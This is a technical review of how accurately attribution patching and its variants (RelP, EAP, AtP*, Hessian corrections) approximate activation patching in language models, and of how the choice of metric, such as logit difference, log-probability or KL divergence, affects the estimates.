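Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the attention calculation unchanged. For models whose MLP layers multiply two signals, they added a rule that splits the credit between the two. RelP takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. The table gives the correlation with activation patching on IOI prompts, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
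|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
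| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

Both methods use the same logit difference, so the gap between their results comes entirely from how they handle the network. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, attribution patching shows no correlation with activation patching, while the other method's correlation is nearly perfect. A linear metric alone therefore doesn't make attribution patching reliable.

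The table doesn't show which of RelP's changes matters most, because the researchers applied them together. Since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small didn't help with the residual stream, the activation functions are the more likely source of the improvement there. Plain attribution patching is mostly reliable for attention outputs, except in GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B. In Qwen2-7B, even RelP reaches a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.62. These correlations don't show whether the estimates have the right size.

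### Connections in an attention-only model

Agreement can be weak even in a model without MLP layers, which has no such activation functions. Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the connections between components, on a four-layer attention-only model that completes Python docstrings. This experiment produced the R² of 0.27 and the fitted slope of 0.531. The slope alone is poor evidence of overestimation, but the researchers also examined some of the worst cases directly.

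They took the connection with the largest estimate and moved its activation in small steps from the clean value to the corrupted one, recording the logit difference at each step. Corrupting this connection slightly improved the model's performance, which they hadn't expected. The curve was concave, rising fastest at the start and then levelling off. EAP extrapolates from the initial slope, so it predicts too large an increase. The other outliers on their plot behaved the same way. This shows that EAP overestimates the effects of those connections, but it doesn't show whether EAP overestimates the rest.

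With a logit difference as the metric, the nonlinearity must come from LayerNorm or from attention, which multiplies the values by weights from its own softmax. A docstring prompt may be an exception because it offers several wrong argument names. A metric that subtracts the highest wrong logit is only piecewise linear, with a kink wherever the wrong name with the highest logit changes.

The docstring result also counts against the simple rule that attribution patching is accurate for small patches. Its estimates were poor even for single connections, where a patch changes only one component's contribution to another's input. This is a smaller change than replacing a whole layer's output.

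Even so, EAP was good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, an automated method that tests connections by activation patching, on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. EAP recovered those circuits best on two of the three tasks. EAP used task-specific metrics throughout, which avoided the zero gradient of KL divergence. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept improved the docstring result further. A good ranking of connections is enough for this kind of search, and circuits worked out by hand are an imperfect standard.

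### Neurons in models with up to 32 billion parameters

For individual neurons, the estimates are much more accurate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* covers MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on three tasks: IOI, completing facts and matching verbs to their subjects. The metric is the logit of the correct token minus that of the other prompt's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, plain attribution patching's total error was 1.4% to 1.8% of the total true effect. In the two Qwen models, the error was below 2% on every task after exact measurements of at most 16 neurons per layer.

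The remaining errors follow patterns that researchers can use. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on one set of prompts predicted its error on another well. Errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign, but not always. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer erred in the same direction in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the task.

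The paper's method, Guided-AP, uses both patterns. It measures 256 neurons per layer exactly, out of 14,336 in Gemma-2-9B. Of these, 64 are a sample that covers small and large estimates evenly, and the other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. The method adds the sample's median error to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't measure.

This lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 20% on verbs and 26% on facts, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

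Rounding, rather than curvature, may cause part of the shared error. Every true effect is a patched run's metric minus the same clean-run value, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects together. Across thousands of neurons with effects close to zero, even a tiny shift adds up. When the researchers recalculated the reference logits at higher precision, the improvement in Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%. Most of the improvement remained, but at errors of 1% or 2%, numerical precision starts to matter as well as the choice of metric.

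Errors that recur across prompts are more harmful because averaging doesn't remove them. The researchers measured the exact effects of some attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 prompt groups, then used each head's average error to correct its estimated average effect on 100 new groups. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The method selected which heads to measure by the size of their estimates, so the measured errors were probably not typical of those heads on other prompts.

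## Log-probability in Pythia models

When the metric is log-probability, the output softmax can add to the error from the network. Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the right answer for all their main results, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less compute than the other fast methods they tried. However, they scored only how it ranked the components, and on a single prompt a saturated output softmax distorts the ranking much less than the estimated effect sizes.

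### Models, components and prompts

The experiments covered four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Attention and MLP neurons had separate experiments. The attention components were the query, key, value and output vectors of each head. Each token position counts separately, so one neuron at two positions is two components.

They patched each neuron's value after its activation function. Activation patching gives the same result before or after the function, but the metric responds more linearly to the value after it. Consistent with this, Zhang and Wang later found that their second-order correction removed 56% to 67% of the top-5 error when they patched neurons before the activation function, but only 2% to 7% when they patched them after it.

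Most of the experiments used one of three prompt pairs:

| Pair | Clean prompt | Prompt that supplies the patch | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | City: Barcelona, Country: | City: Beijing, Country: | Spain |
| IOI | When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to | When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to | Jessica |
| Random | Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously | also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when | think |

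The random pair tests whether attribution patching still works when the two prompts are unrelated. Kramár and colleagues chose city and random pairs in which Pythia-410M had a low loss on both prompts. They also used two larger sets of pairs. The set for attention has 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the set for neurons has 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an". They patched in the noising direction, so the gradients come from the clean run.

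### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues scored each method by how many forward passes a researcher needs to find the K largest true effects, checking components in order of the absolute size of their estimates. This cost is

C(K) = E + R(K),

where E is the cost of making the estimates and R(K) is how far down the list the researcher must go to reach the last of those K components. A perfect list has R(K) = K.

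A single important component ranked too low can dominate this measure. If the three most important components are ranked 1st, 2nd and 500th, finding the top two takes 2 measurements and finding the top three takes 500. Every larger K then also takes at least 500 measurements.

To compare methods with a single number, the researchers divide C(K) by K, the cost with a perfect list and no estimation cost, and take a weighted geometric mean over K:

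relative cost = exp [ Σ (1/K) log(C(K)/K) / Σ (1/K) ].

The weights 1/K give the top ten components about as much influence as the next ninety.

The competing methods were all forms of activation patching. The simplest one patches components in random order. Subsampling patches random sets of components, then compares the average effect of sets that include a given component with the average effect of sets that don't. Two others patch components in blocks and search the blocks with the largest effects first.

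Plain attribution patching beat all of these and was only somewhat less effective on the random pair than on the city and IOI pairs. It also did well on the two larger sets. Few misses remained, even for AtP\*, the corrected version of the method. Requiring only 90% of the top K components on the city and IOI pairs removed most of the extra computation in Pythia-12B.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues traced the worst misses to two causes, saturated attention and cancellation. Cancellation occurs when a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, is offset by its indirect effect, through later layers. For example, a direct effect of +10 and an indirect effect of −9 give a true effect of 1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, a 10% error, the estimated total is only 0.1.

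Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In Pythia-12B on the city pair, it greatly improved the ranks of the three neurons that attribution patching had missed worst. These neurons' direct effects were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. Since the third has no direct effect, if cancellation caused attribution patching to miss it, the cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

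The metric partly determines which effects cancel. If one path raises Mary's logit by 1 and another raises John's by 1, the two cancel exactly in the logit difference. In the average clean IOI run in GPT-2 small, the same two changes contribute about +0.51 and −0.014 to the log-probability estimate, so they hardly cancel. Changing the metric may therefore make an easily missed component easy to find.

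### Saturated attention and the query-key fix

An attention head uses its own softmax to turn scores, which are scaled products of queries and keys, into weights. If a patch changes only one key, the weight a given query puts on that key follows a sigmoid curve, which is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1. The table compares the exact change in weight with the change the gradient predicts.

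| Weight in the clean run | Change in score | Predicted change in weight | Exact change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| 0.99 | −6 | −0.059 | −0.793 |
| 0.50 | −6 | −1.500 | −0.498 |
| 0.01 | +6 | +0.059 | +0.793 |

This kind of saturation changes the ranking. If the metric is equally sensitive to all these weights, the gradient makes the third patch look 25 times as important as the second, even though the second has the larger effect. The output softmax can't cause this error, because the slope of log-probability with respect to each output logit is the same for every component on a given prompt.

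Kramár and colleagues found many misses of this kind among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B on the city pair. Many of the missed components were ones whose patches changed an attention weight substantially. The query-key fix recalculates the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate becomes

Σ [α_patched(t) − α_clean(t)] · ∂M/∂α(t),

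where α(t) is the attention weight on position t and the sum runs over all positions.

Keys take more computation, because many positions can attend to the same key. Recalculating every softmax for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But when only one score changes, the other weights keep their relative proportions, so a sigmoid gives the new weight on the patched key and a single factor rescales all the others. This makes the time proportional to the square of the prompt's length. The fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes, and it accounted for most of the improvement in the attention rankings on the city pair.

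Saturated attention matters only when a patch changes an attention score a lot. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a small weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. They also found that replacing the whole residual stream still had 90% of its effect when they froze the attention weights. Saturated attention is therefore probably a smaller problem for patches to the residual stream than for patches to queries and keys.

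The fix doesn't correct saturation in the output softmax. The term ∂M/∂α is still computed on the clean run, through that softmax, so it can be far too small when the model is nearly certain of the answer. Changing the metric to a logit difference doesn't correct saturation in the attention softmax. An experiment that patches queries and keys and uses log-probability as its metric can have both problems.

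### Reasons for using log-probability

Kramár and colleagues give two reasons for preferring log-probability to the logit difference. The logit difference is linear in the final logits and "thus might favor AtP", their name for attribution patching. It also requires choosing a wrong answer, and that choice may not be meaningful when several answers are plausible. Their own IOI pair has this problem, because Michael and Jessica are equally sensible completions after "Ashley gave a drink to", so the second prompt doesn't make Michael the natural wrong answer.

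It is reasonable to worry that a linear metric would favour attribution patching, but it would also help some of the competing methods. Subsampling and the block methods assume that the effect of patching several components together is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Log-probability can break this assumption even in a linear network. In a model with two possible answers and a logit difference of 4, two patches that each lower the difference by 2 would each lower the log-probability by 0.109 separately, but by 0.675 together. Using log-probability may therefore have hurt both attribution patching and these competitors, and it isn't clear which it hurt more.

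### Other metrics and denoising

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues compare true and estimated ranks in Pythia-12B, on the IOI pair and on the set of 120 IOI pairs. They use three metrics: the logit difference, the log-odds of the right answer, and presumably their usual loss. They conclude from the scatter plots that their method isn't sensitive to the choice of metric.

The log-odds can be written as

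log [p / (1 − p)] = z(right) − log Σ exp z(v), with the sum running over every token v except the right answer.

The log-odds have a slope of exactly 1 with respect to the right answer's logit, so they don't flatten as p approaches 1. But they are nonlinear in a wrong answer's logit. In the average clean IOI run in GPT-2 small, raising John's logit by 5 lowers Mary's log-odds by 1.62, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.14.

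On a single prompt, log-probability and log-odds were bound to give similar results. Their gradients differ only by the factor 1 − p, so the attribution patching estimates have the same ranking under both metrics, with or without the query-key fix or GradDrop. The rankings of the true effects, measured by activation patching, can differ only because the effects are sorted by absolute size.

The comparison with the logit difference is more informative, as is the comparison on the 120 pairs, where 1 − p can vary between prompts. But all 120 pairs use the same sentence template and the same six names, so p may not vary much. A mix of easy and hard prompts would be a tougher test, because log-probability estimates from clean runs give much less weight to easy prompts.

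The appendix covers only AtP\* on attention components in one model and one task. It doesn't show whether plain attribution patching is equally insensitive to the metric, or whether the result holds for neurons or factual prompts. In contrast, *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares gradient-based rankings of prompt tokens and finds a Spearman correlation of only 0.47 between log-probability and probability. A single gradient for a single output token can't produce that gap, since the two gradients differ by a constant factor. The method may have combined gradients from several points, or numerical error may have contributed.

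Changing the patching direction had a clearer effect. The rankings from AtP\* on IOI looked notably worse for denoising than for noising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. They suggested that the denoising plots for the logit difference and the log-odds look alike because the model puts most of its probability on the two names in IOI prompts. If it put all of its probability there, the log-odds would equal the logit difference.

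If the rankings are also worse under the logit difference, output saturation can't fully explain the problem. Neither can denoising alone, since Nanda found good agreement for attention heads in GPT-2 small with denoising and a logit difference. The third name in the Pythia prompts may be a cause. No name appears twice in the Ashley prompt, so restoring a single component may have little effect until others are restored too. Many true effects would then be close to zero, and their ranks would mean little.

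Kramár and colleagues are more cautious in their recommendations than in the appendix. They say their advice is best supported when the metric is cross-entropy on the clean prompt's next token, the patched nodes are attention components or neurons, and the prompts are focused. They urge care outside those conditions.

### Low loss and effect sizes

A low loss means the model gives the right answer a high probability, where log-probability is flattest, so the estimates on the city and random pairs could be several times too small. Verified recall wouldn't show this error if all the estimates shrank by the same factor, but it can show that estimates are weaker for components that mainly raise a wrong answer's logit.

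Zhang and Wang used log-probability to measure the effect sizes of attention heads in Pythia-410M. The table gives the top-5 relative error of attribution patching and of integrated gradients with ten points along the path.

| Task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% |
| Greater-Than | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Factual prompts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

These errors are large, but saturation probably explains only a small part of them on IOI and factual prompts. Integrated gradients add up the slope along the whole path, so with enough points they give the true effect for any smooth metric. They should therefore remove the error caused by curvature in either the metric or the network, but on factual prompts they removed only about 5 of the 69 percentage points.

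On IOI, using about 40 points instead of ten left a slightly larger error, 18.8%, although more points might have helped if the metric changed sharply along the path. Much of the remaining error may come from numerical problems or from a mismatch between what the estimate and the experiment measure. Saturation could explain more of the error on Greater-Than, but Zhang and Wang didn't repeat the test with a logit difference, so the share due to the output softmax is unknown.

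Zhang and Wang's rank correlations also look worse than the results of Kramár and colleagues would suggest, with a Kendall's τ as low as 0.35 for Pythia-410M. But τ counts every pair of heads, including pairs in which both effects are tiny, while verified recall depends only on where the largest effects appear in the list. Attribution patching can therefore order most heads poorly and still be a good filter. Zhang and Wang also scored whole heads and left out AtP\* because it works at a different level of detail, so their results don't show how much the query-key fix would have helped.

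## Five metrics compared on the same neurons in Pythia-410M

Zhang and Wang used log-probability in their main experiments, but an appendix compares five metrics on the same 128 neurons of Pythia-410M. The neurons are in layer 23, the last of the model's 24 layers (numbered from 0). Each patch replaces a neuron's input to its activation function.

| Metric | Attribution patching error | Linear in the logits? |
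|---|---|---|
| Single logit | 33.3% | Yes |
| Logit difference | 38.9% | Yes |
| Log-probability | 40.9% | No |
| Probability | 40.9% | No |
| Cross-entropy | 40.9% | No |

The metrics rank as expected if the output softmax adds error, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. The overlap isn't conclusive either, because a neuron that is hard to estimate under one metric is usually hard to estimate under the others, and this shared variation widens every interval without affecting the gaps between metrics. A confidence interval for the difference between two metrics, calculated neuron by neuron, would be more informative.

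The last row adds no information, because cross-entropy is just the log-probability with its sign flipped.

### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang also tested how much of each error they could remove by adding the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, to the estimate. Writing out the whole Hessian H would be expensive, but the correction needs only its product with the patch δ:

1. Run the model and backpropagate to get the metric's gradient, keeping the record of the calculation so that a second backward pass can differentiate the gradient itself.
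2. Multiply the gradient by δ and sum. This gives the ordinary attribution patching estimate.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, holding δ constant. This gives Hδ.
4. Multiply Hδ by δ, sum, halve the result and add it to the estimate.

For one component, this takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. Correcting many components adds even more time, because each needs its own second backward pass. On models with 8 billion or more parameters, the correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

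A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. For attention heads in Pythia-410M on IOI, it raised the top-5 relative error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Splitting the patch into five steps, with a new gradient and correction at each, lowered the error to 18.0%. With K steps, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

The same term gives a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|),

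which is the size of the correction relative to the estimate. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th had an estimate of 0.174, a corrected estimate of 0.404 and a true effect of 0.765. Its score was 1.32, far above the suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

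Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component and correcting only the flagged ones. They report 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. But computing the score requires the correction term, so the 28% seems to leave out the compute used for scoring. The reduction is more convincing if the flagged components then get the multi-step version.

The score can also miss saturation. In the two-answer model, when the logit difference rises from 0 to 4, the score for the effect on probability is zero, even though the estimate is twice the true effect.

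### Does the softmax explain the differences?

For the layer-23 neurons, the correction reduced the error by 72% with the single logit and by 62% with log-probability. Zhang and Wang's figures fit poorly with their explanation that the metrics differ because the softmax adds curvature.

The largest increase in error, 5.6 percentage points, is from the single logit to the logit difference, and neither metric includes the softmax. The error rises by only 2.0 more points from the logit difference to log-probability, so softmax curvature can directly account for at most about a quarter of the total increase.

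The patches also seem to have been tiny. The errors for log-probability and probability differ by at most 0.03%, which puts a rough limit on how far the output moved. If a patch changes the log-probability by x, the probability changes by a factor of eˣ, or about 1 + x + x²/2. Both estimates come from the same gradient, apart from the constant factor p, so their relative errors differ by about |x|/2 times the ratio of the estimate to the true effect. With an estimate 41% too low, a difference of 0.03 percentage points means that x is about 0.001. Such a patch would move a probability of 0.49 to about 0.4905 or 0.4895. (If the 0.03% compares averages or medians, positive and negative shifts could partly cancel, and individual patches could be larger.)

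If a patch of this size changes only the right answer's logit, and that answer starts at a probability of 0.49, softmax curvature adds an error of about 0.05% of the estimate. This is far too small to explain even the 2-point gap.

An exception is a neuron that moves many logits by around 0.05 in different directions but has a net effect of only 0.001 on the right answer's log-probability. The curvature of log-probability contributes an error of half the variance of the logit changes, here about 0.00125, which is larger than the effect itself. Comparing log-probability with probability can't reveal this error, because both have the same variance term. Neurons like this could raise the error for log-probability, but there would have to be many of them to change a typical figure much.

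Softmax curvature also doesn't easily explain the results of the correction. With patches this small, nearly all the error from the softmax would be second-order, and the correction removes second-order error. The percentage reduction should therefore have been larger for log-probability than for the single logit, but it was smaller. If the reductions applied directly to the figures in the table, the remaining errors would be about 9% for the single logit and 16% for log-probability, leaving most of the gap.

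### The neuron's own activation function

Little of the network comes after a neuron in layer 23, the last layer. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced these models, describes layers that compute attention and the MLP in parallel. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula for this design as x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x)), where x is the residual stream, FF is the MLP and LN₁ and LN₂ are LayerNorms. The output of a layer-23 neuron is therefore added directly to the residual stream, and only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix come between it and the logits.

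That leaves the neuron's own activation function as the most likely source of the error common to all five metrics. Pythia uses the same function as GPT-2, xΦ(x). If a patch raises a neuron's input from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.841, but the gradient predicts a rise of 0.5, which is 41% too low. Adding the second-order term gives 0.899, which is 7% too high. The curvature of a single activation function can therefore produce an error as large as those in the table, and the second-order term can remove most of it.

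If everything after the activation function were linear, each metric would multiply both the true and the estimated change in a neuron's output by the same slope. The slope would cancel in the relative error, so each neuron would have the same relative error under all five metrics.

Zhang and Wang's wider results support this account. The table gives their median errors for neurons, in log-probability, for patching before and after the activation function.

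| Model | Before the activation function | After the activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 6.2% |

The median error is only 4% to 6% when patching after the activation function, even though the rest of the network and the output softmax are still in place. So for a typical neuron, most of the error comes from the activation function rather than from the softmax or anything else after it.

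This conflicts with Zhang and Wang's main claim, that the downstream network causes most of the error and the component's own nonlinearity causes little. Their evidence includes a test in which they tried to correct estimates using only the curvature of the activation function, f″, and got errors above 750%. But the correction they write down, ½ f″(z)δ², leaves out a factor. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the metric M with respect to the neuron's input z is

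M″ · f′(z)² + M′ · f″(z),

where M′ and M″ are the metric's derivatives with respect to the neuron's output. A linear network makes M″ zero but still passes on the curvature f″, multiplied by the slope M′. If a neuron barely affects the output, M′ is tiny, and a correction without it can be hundreds of times too large. The failure of that correction therefore doesn't show that the activation function is unimportant. The claim may still be true of attention heads, which have no activation function of this kind after their output.

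### Other possible causes of the gap

What else could separate 33% from 41%? The published figures don't settle this, so the following explanations are inferences.

The way the errors are combined may affect this comparison, and Zhang and Wang don't specify which error measure they used. Suppose that the estimates for neurons A and B are 20% and 60% too low under every metric, and that the combined error is the summed errors divided by the summed effects. If A has twice B's effect on the single logit, the combined error is 33%. If A and B have equal effects on the log-probability, it is 40%. The combined error differs because the two metrics weight the neurons differently, even though each neuron's percentage error is the same under both.

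If the figures are medians of the neurons' relative errors, this weighting does not affect them. The final LayerNorm is then the only smooth nonlinearity that could give the same neuron different errors under the two linear metrics. Its contribution should usually be small, because one neuron rarely changes the length of the residual stream by much. It could matter for a neuron that moves both answers' logits by almost the same amount, because the true effect on their difference would be close to zero and even a small absolute error would be a large relative error.

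The single logit also differs in that it includes any shift common to all tokens. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* ranked prompt tokens using the logit and log-probability as targets, and found a Spearman correlation of only 0.57 between the rankings. If many of the neurons shift all tokens' logits together, the 33.3% may be partly due to larger effects in the denominator.

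Rounding could add to the errors. Zhang and Wang kept gradients in 32-bit precision but used mixed precision elsewhere. In the common 16-bit format, a logit of 20 can change only in steps of about 0.016, which is far larger than an effect of 0.001. The correction wouldn't have worked so well if rounding had caused most of the error, but rounding could still affect the neurons with the smallest effects.

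Finally, 128 neurons from one layer is a small sample. Even with 5,871 measurements, the 35.2% median has a 95% confidence interval of 31.1% to 39.3%.

### Errors on IOI and factual prompts

Zhang and Wang's main results show a much larger gap, this time between tasks. The table gives the top-5 relative error for attention heads, first for attribution patching, then the five-step correction. The metric is log-probability throughout.

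| Model | IOI | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% → 3.0% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% → 18.0% | 68.7% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% → 2.9% | 41.6% → 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% → 6.6% | 51.7% → 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% → 3.5% | 53.2% → 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 60.8% → 56.9% |

The errors on factual prompts could come from saturation, since a model that knows a fact may give the answer a probability close to 1. They could also come from the corruption, which differs between the two tasks. The IOI pairs swap one name for another, while the factual pairs replace one token near the start with a random token from the vocabulary. A random token can push activations to values they rarely take on ordinary text, so the tasks may differ in the size and kind of the patches as well as in the model's confidence.

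The type of corruption can't fully explain the variation in error either. The Greater-Than prompts also use random tokens, and their errors range from 7.4% in Gemma-2-2B to 44.1% in GPT-2 small.

The five-step results, like those from integrated gradients in Pythia-410M, suggest that saturation is a minor cause of the error on factual prompts. In the two-answer model, when a patch lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, the ordinary log-probability estimate is 89% too small, while the estimate with five corrected steps is less than 4% too small. If this kind of saturation had caused most of the error on factual prompts, the five-step correction should have removed most of it, but it removed between 6% and 23%, depending on the model.

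### An experiment that would isolate the metric

Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a 2025 list of open problems in interpretability, by Sharkey and colleagues, includes whether attribution patching's linear approximation is good enough. Tanyel and Ayvaz's own test used only logit differences. To find out how the metric affects the approximation's accuracy, researchers would need to measure the same large patches with every metric, on prompts with and without a saturated output softmax.

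The patches could cover attention heads and whole MLP outputs from several layers, including many that change the output substantially. Each patched run is needed only once, because the saved logits are enough to compute the true effect under every metric. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, so patching each one at all positions at once on 100 prompts would take 38,400 short forward passes.

The estimates also take little compute. They need only three backward passes per prompt, one each for the right answer's logit, the wrong answer's logit and the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives the gradient of the logit difference, and subtracting the third from the first gives the gradient of the log-probability. Multiplying the log-probability's gradient by p gives the gradient of the probability, and dividing the log-probability's gradient by 1 − p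 gives the gradient of the log-odds.

The saved logits also allow an exact split of each error. Let z and z′ be the logits before and after the patch, g the metric's formula and g_t its slope with respect to token t's logit before the patch. Then

metric error = g(z′) − g(z) − Σ g_t (z′_t − z_t),

network error = Σ g_t (z′_t − z_t) − Δ̂.

The metric error and the network error add up to the total error, Δ − Δ̂, for patches of any size. Suppose a patch lowers Mary's logit by 1 in the average clean IOI run, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.8. The estimated change in log-probability is −0.41 and the true change is −0.63. The total error is therefore −0.22, of which −0.12 comes from the metric and −0.10 from the network.

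Saturation is harder to vary on its own, because prompts with high and low probabilities for the right answer usually differ in other ways too. One can add a constant to the right answer's logit in every run, which raises its probability without changing the activations, the patches or their effects on the logit difference. For example, if Mary's starting probability is 0.49 and a patch lowers Mary's logit by 5, the estimated change in log-probability is 41% too small. Adding 5 to Mary's logit in both runs raises the starting probability to 0.993 and makes the estimate for the same patch 95% too small.

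It would still be necessary to test prompts on which the model is naturally confident, since attention inside the network may also be saturated there. Log-odds would be a useful extra metric on these prompts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing a model's predictions to its training data, points out that log-odds can preserve the attribution signal for tokens the model predicts confidently.

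The error measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* is a good example. It measures true effects in 32-bit precision, pools errors so that near-zero effects don't dominate, and compares methods by resampling the same groups of prompts for both. Comparing two metrics this way would give a confidence interval for the gap between them, which the overlapping intervals for the 128 neurons don't provide. Repeating the measurements with the gradient taken at the corrupted run would show whether the metric error changes sign, as the shape of the log-probability curve implies.

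## KL divergence and its zero gradient

KL divergence from the clean output is the one common metric that attribution patching can't estimate from the clean run. The divergence is zero there and can never be negative, so the clean run is a minimum and the gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore gives every component an estimate of zero, whatever its true effect.

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to token t's logit is

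p(t) − p_clean(t),

where p_clean is the output distribution of the clean run and p is the distribution at the point where the gradient is taken. At the clean run, this difference is zero for every token, so backpropagation has nothing to pass back to the components. The cause isn't saturation, because KL divergence is flat at the clean run even when the model is undecided. Any smooth measure of distance from the clean output, such as the squared change in the logit difference, has the same problem.

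### ACDC's use of KL divergence

The zero gradient matters because researchers have good reasons to use KL divergence. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) recommended it for ACDC, a method the paper introduced for finding circuits. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it swaps in the corrupted activation and measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the reduced model's. If the divergence rises by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. The zero gradient doesn't affect ACDC because it reruns the model instead of using a gradient.

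Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence doesn't require a chosen answer and can't score a circuit as better than the full model. Removing the heads that favour the wrong name raises the logit difference, and in Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments, some small circuits reached values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. When ACDC used the logit difference, it never found the heads that work against the right name. With KL divergence it did find them, but only at thresholds so low that it also kept many heads that earlier researchers hadn't identified as part of the circuit.

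The researchers compared ACDC's circuits with ones worked out by hand, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect method. The curve plots the share of the circuit's connections that a method finds against the share of other connections it wrongly includes.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
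| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 |

KL divergence was far better on two tasks and about equal on the third. (The paper's text says that the task metric worked better on docstrings, but its table has KL slightly ahead.)

Syed and colleagues couldn't follow this recommendation when they introduced EAP later that year, because of the zero gradient. EAP recovered the circuit best on two of their three tasks. On the third, ACDC did best using KL divergence, the metric that EAP couldn't use.

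Conmy and colleagues also have a puzzling result for HISP, a pruning method whose formula they adapted to match attribution patching's, apart from taking absolute values. Under KL divergence all its scores should be zero, yet they report areas between 0.69 and 0.81. Perhaps the code took the gradient somewhere other than the clean run. Or rounding errors may have left tiny gradients, which HISP's layer-by-layer normalisation would have scaled up into a ranking.

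### The Fisher information term

Since the first-order term is zero, the leading term for a small patch is the second-order one. The second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to the logits form the same softmax covariance matrix as those of cross-entropy,

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

also known as the Fisher information of the output distribution. It measures how quickly the distribution changes as the logits change. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the component's activation, the first-order changes in the logits are u = Jδ, and

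KL ≈ ½ δᵀJᵀFJδ = ½ [Σ p(t) u(t)² − (Σ p(t) u(t))²].

At the clean run, the second-order term of KL divergence is the log-probability's variance term with the opposite sign. It doesn't include the network's own curvature, whereas the second-order term of a logit difference comes only from that curvature.

In the average clean IOI run, lowering Mary's logit by 1 gives a Fisher estimate of 0.125, close to the true KL divergence of 0.119. Raising John's logit by 5 gives an estimate of only 0.17, while the true divergence is 1.05.

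The Hessian-vector method could compute this term, but it needs a separate backward pass for each component. (Its reliability score would be undefined, since it divides by an estimate of zero.) There is a cheaper way, because F is also an average of squared gradients:

½ δᵀJᵀFJδ = ½ Σ p(t) [∇ log p(t) · δ]².

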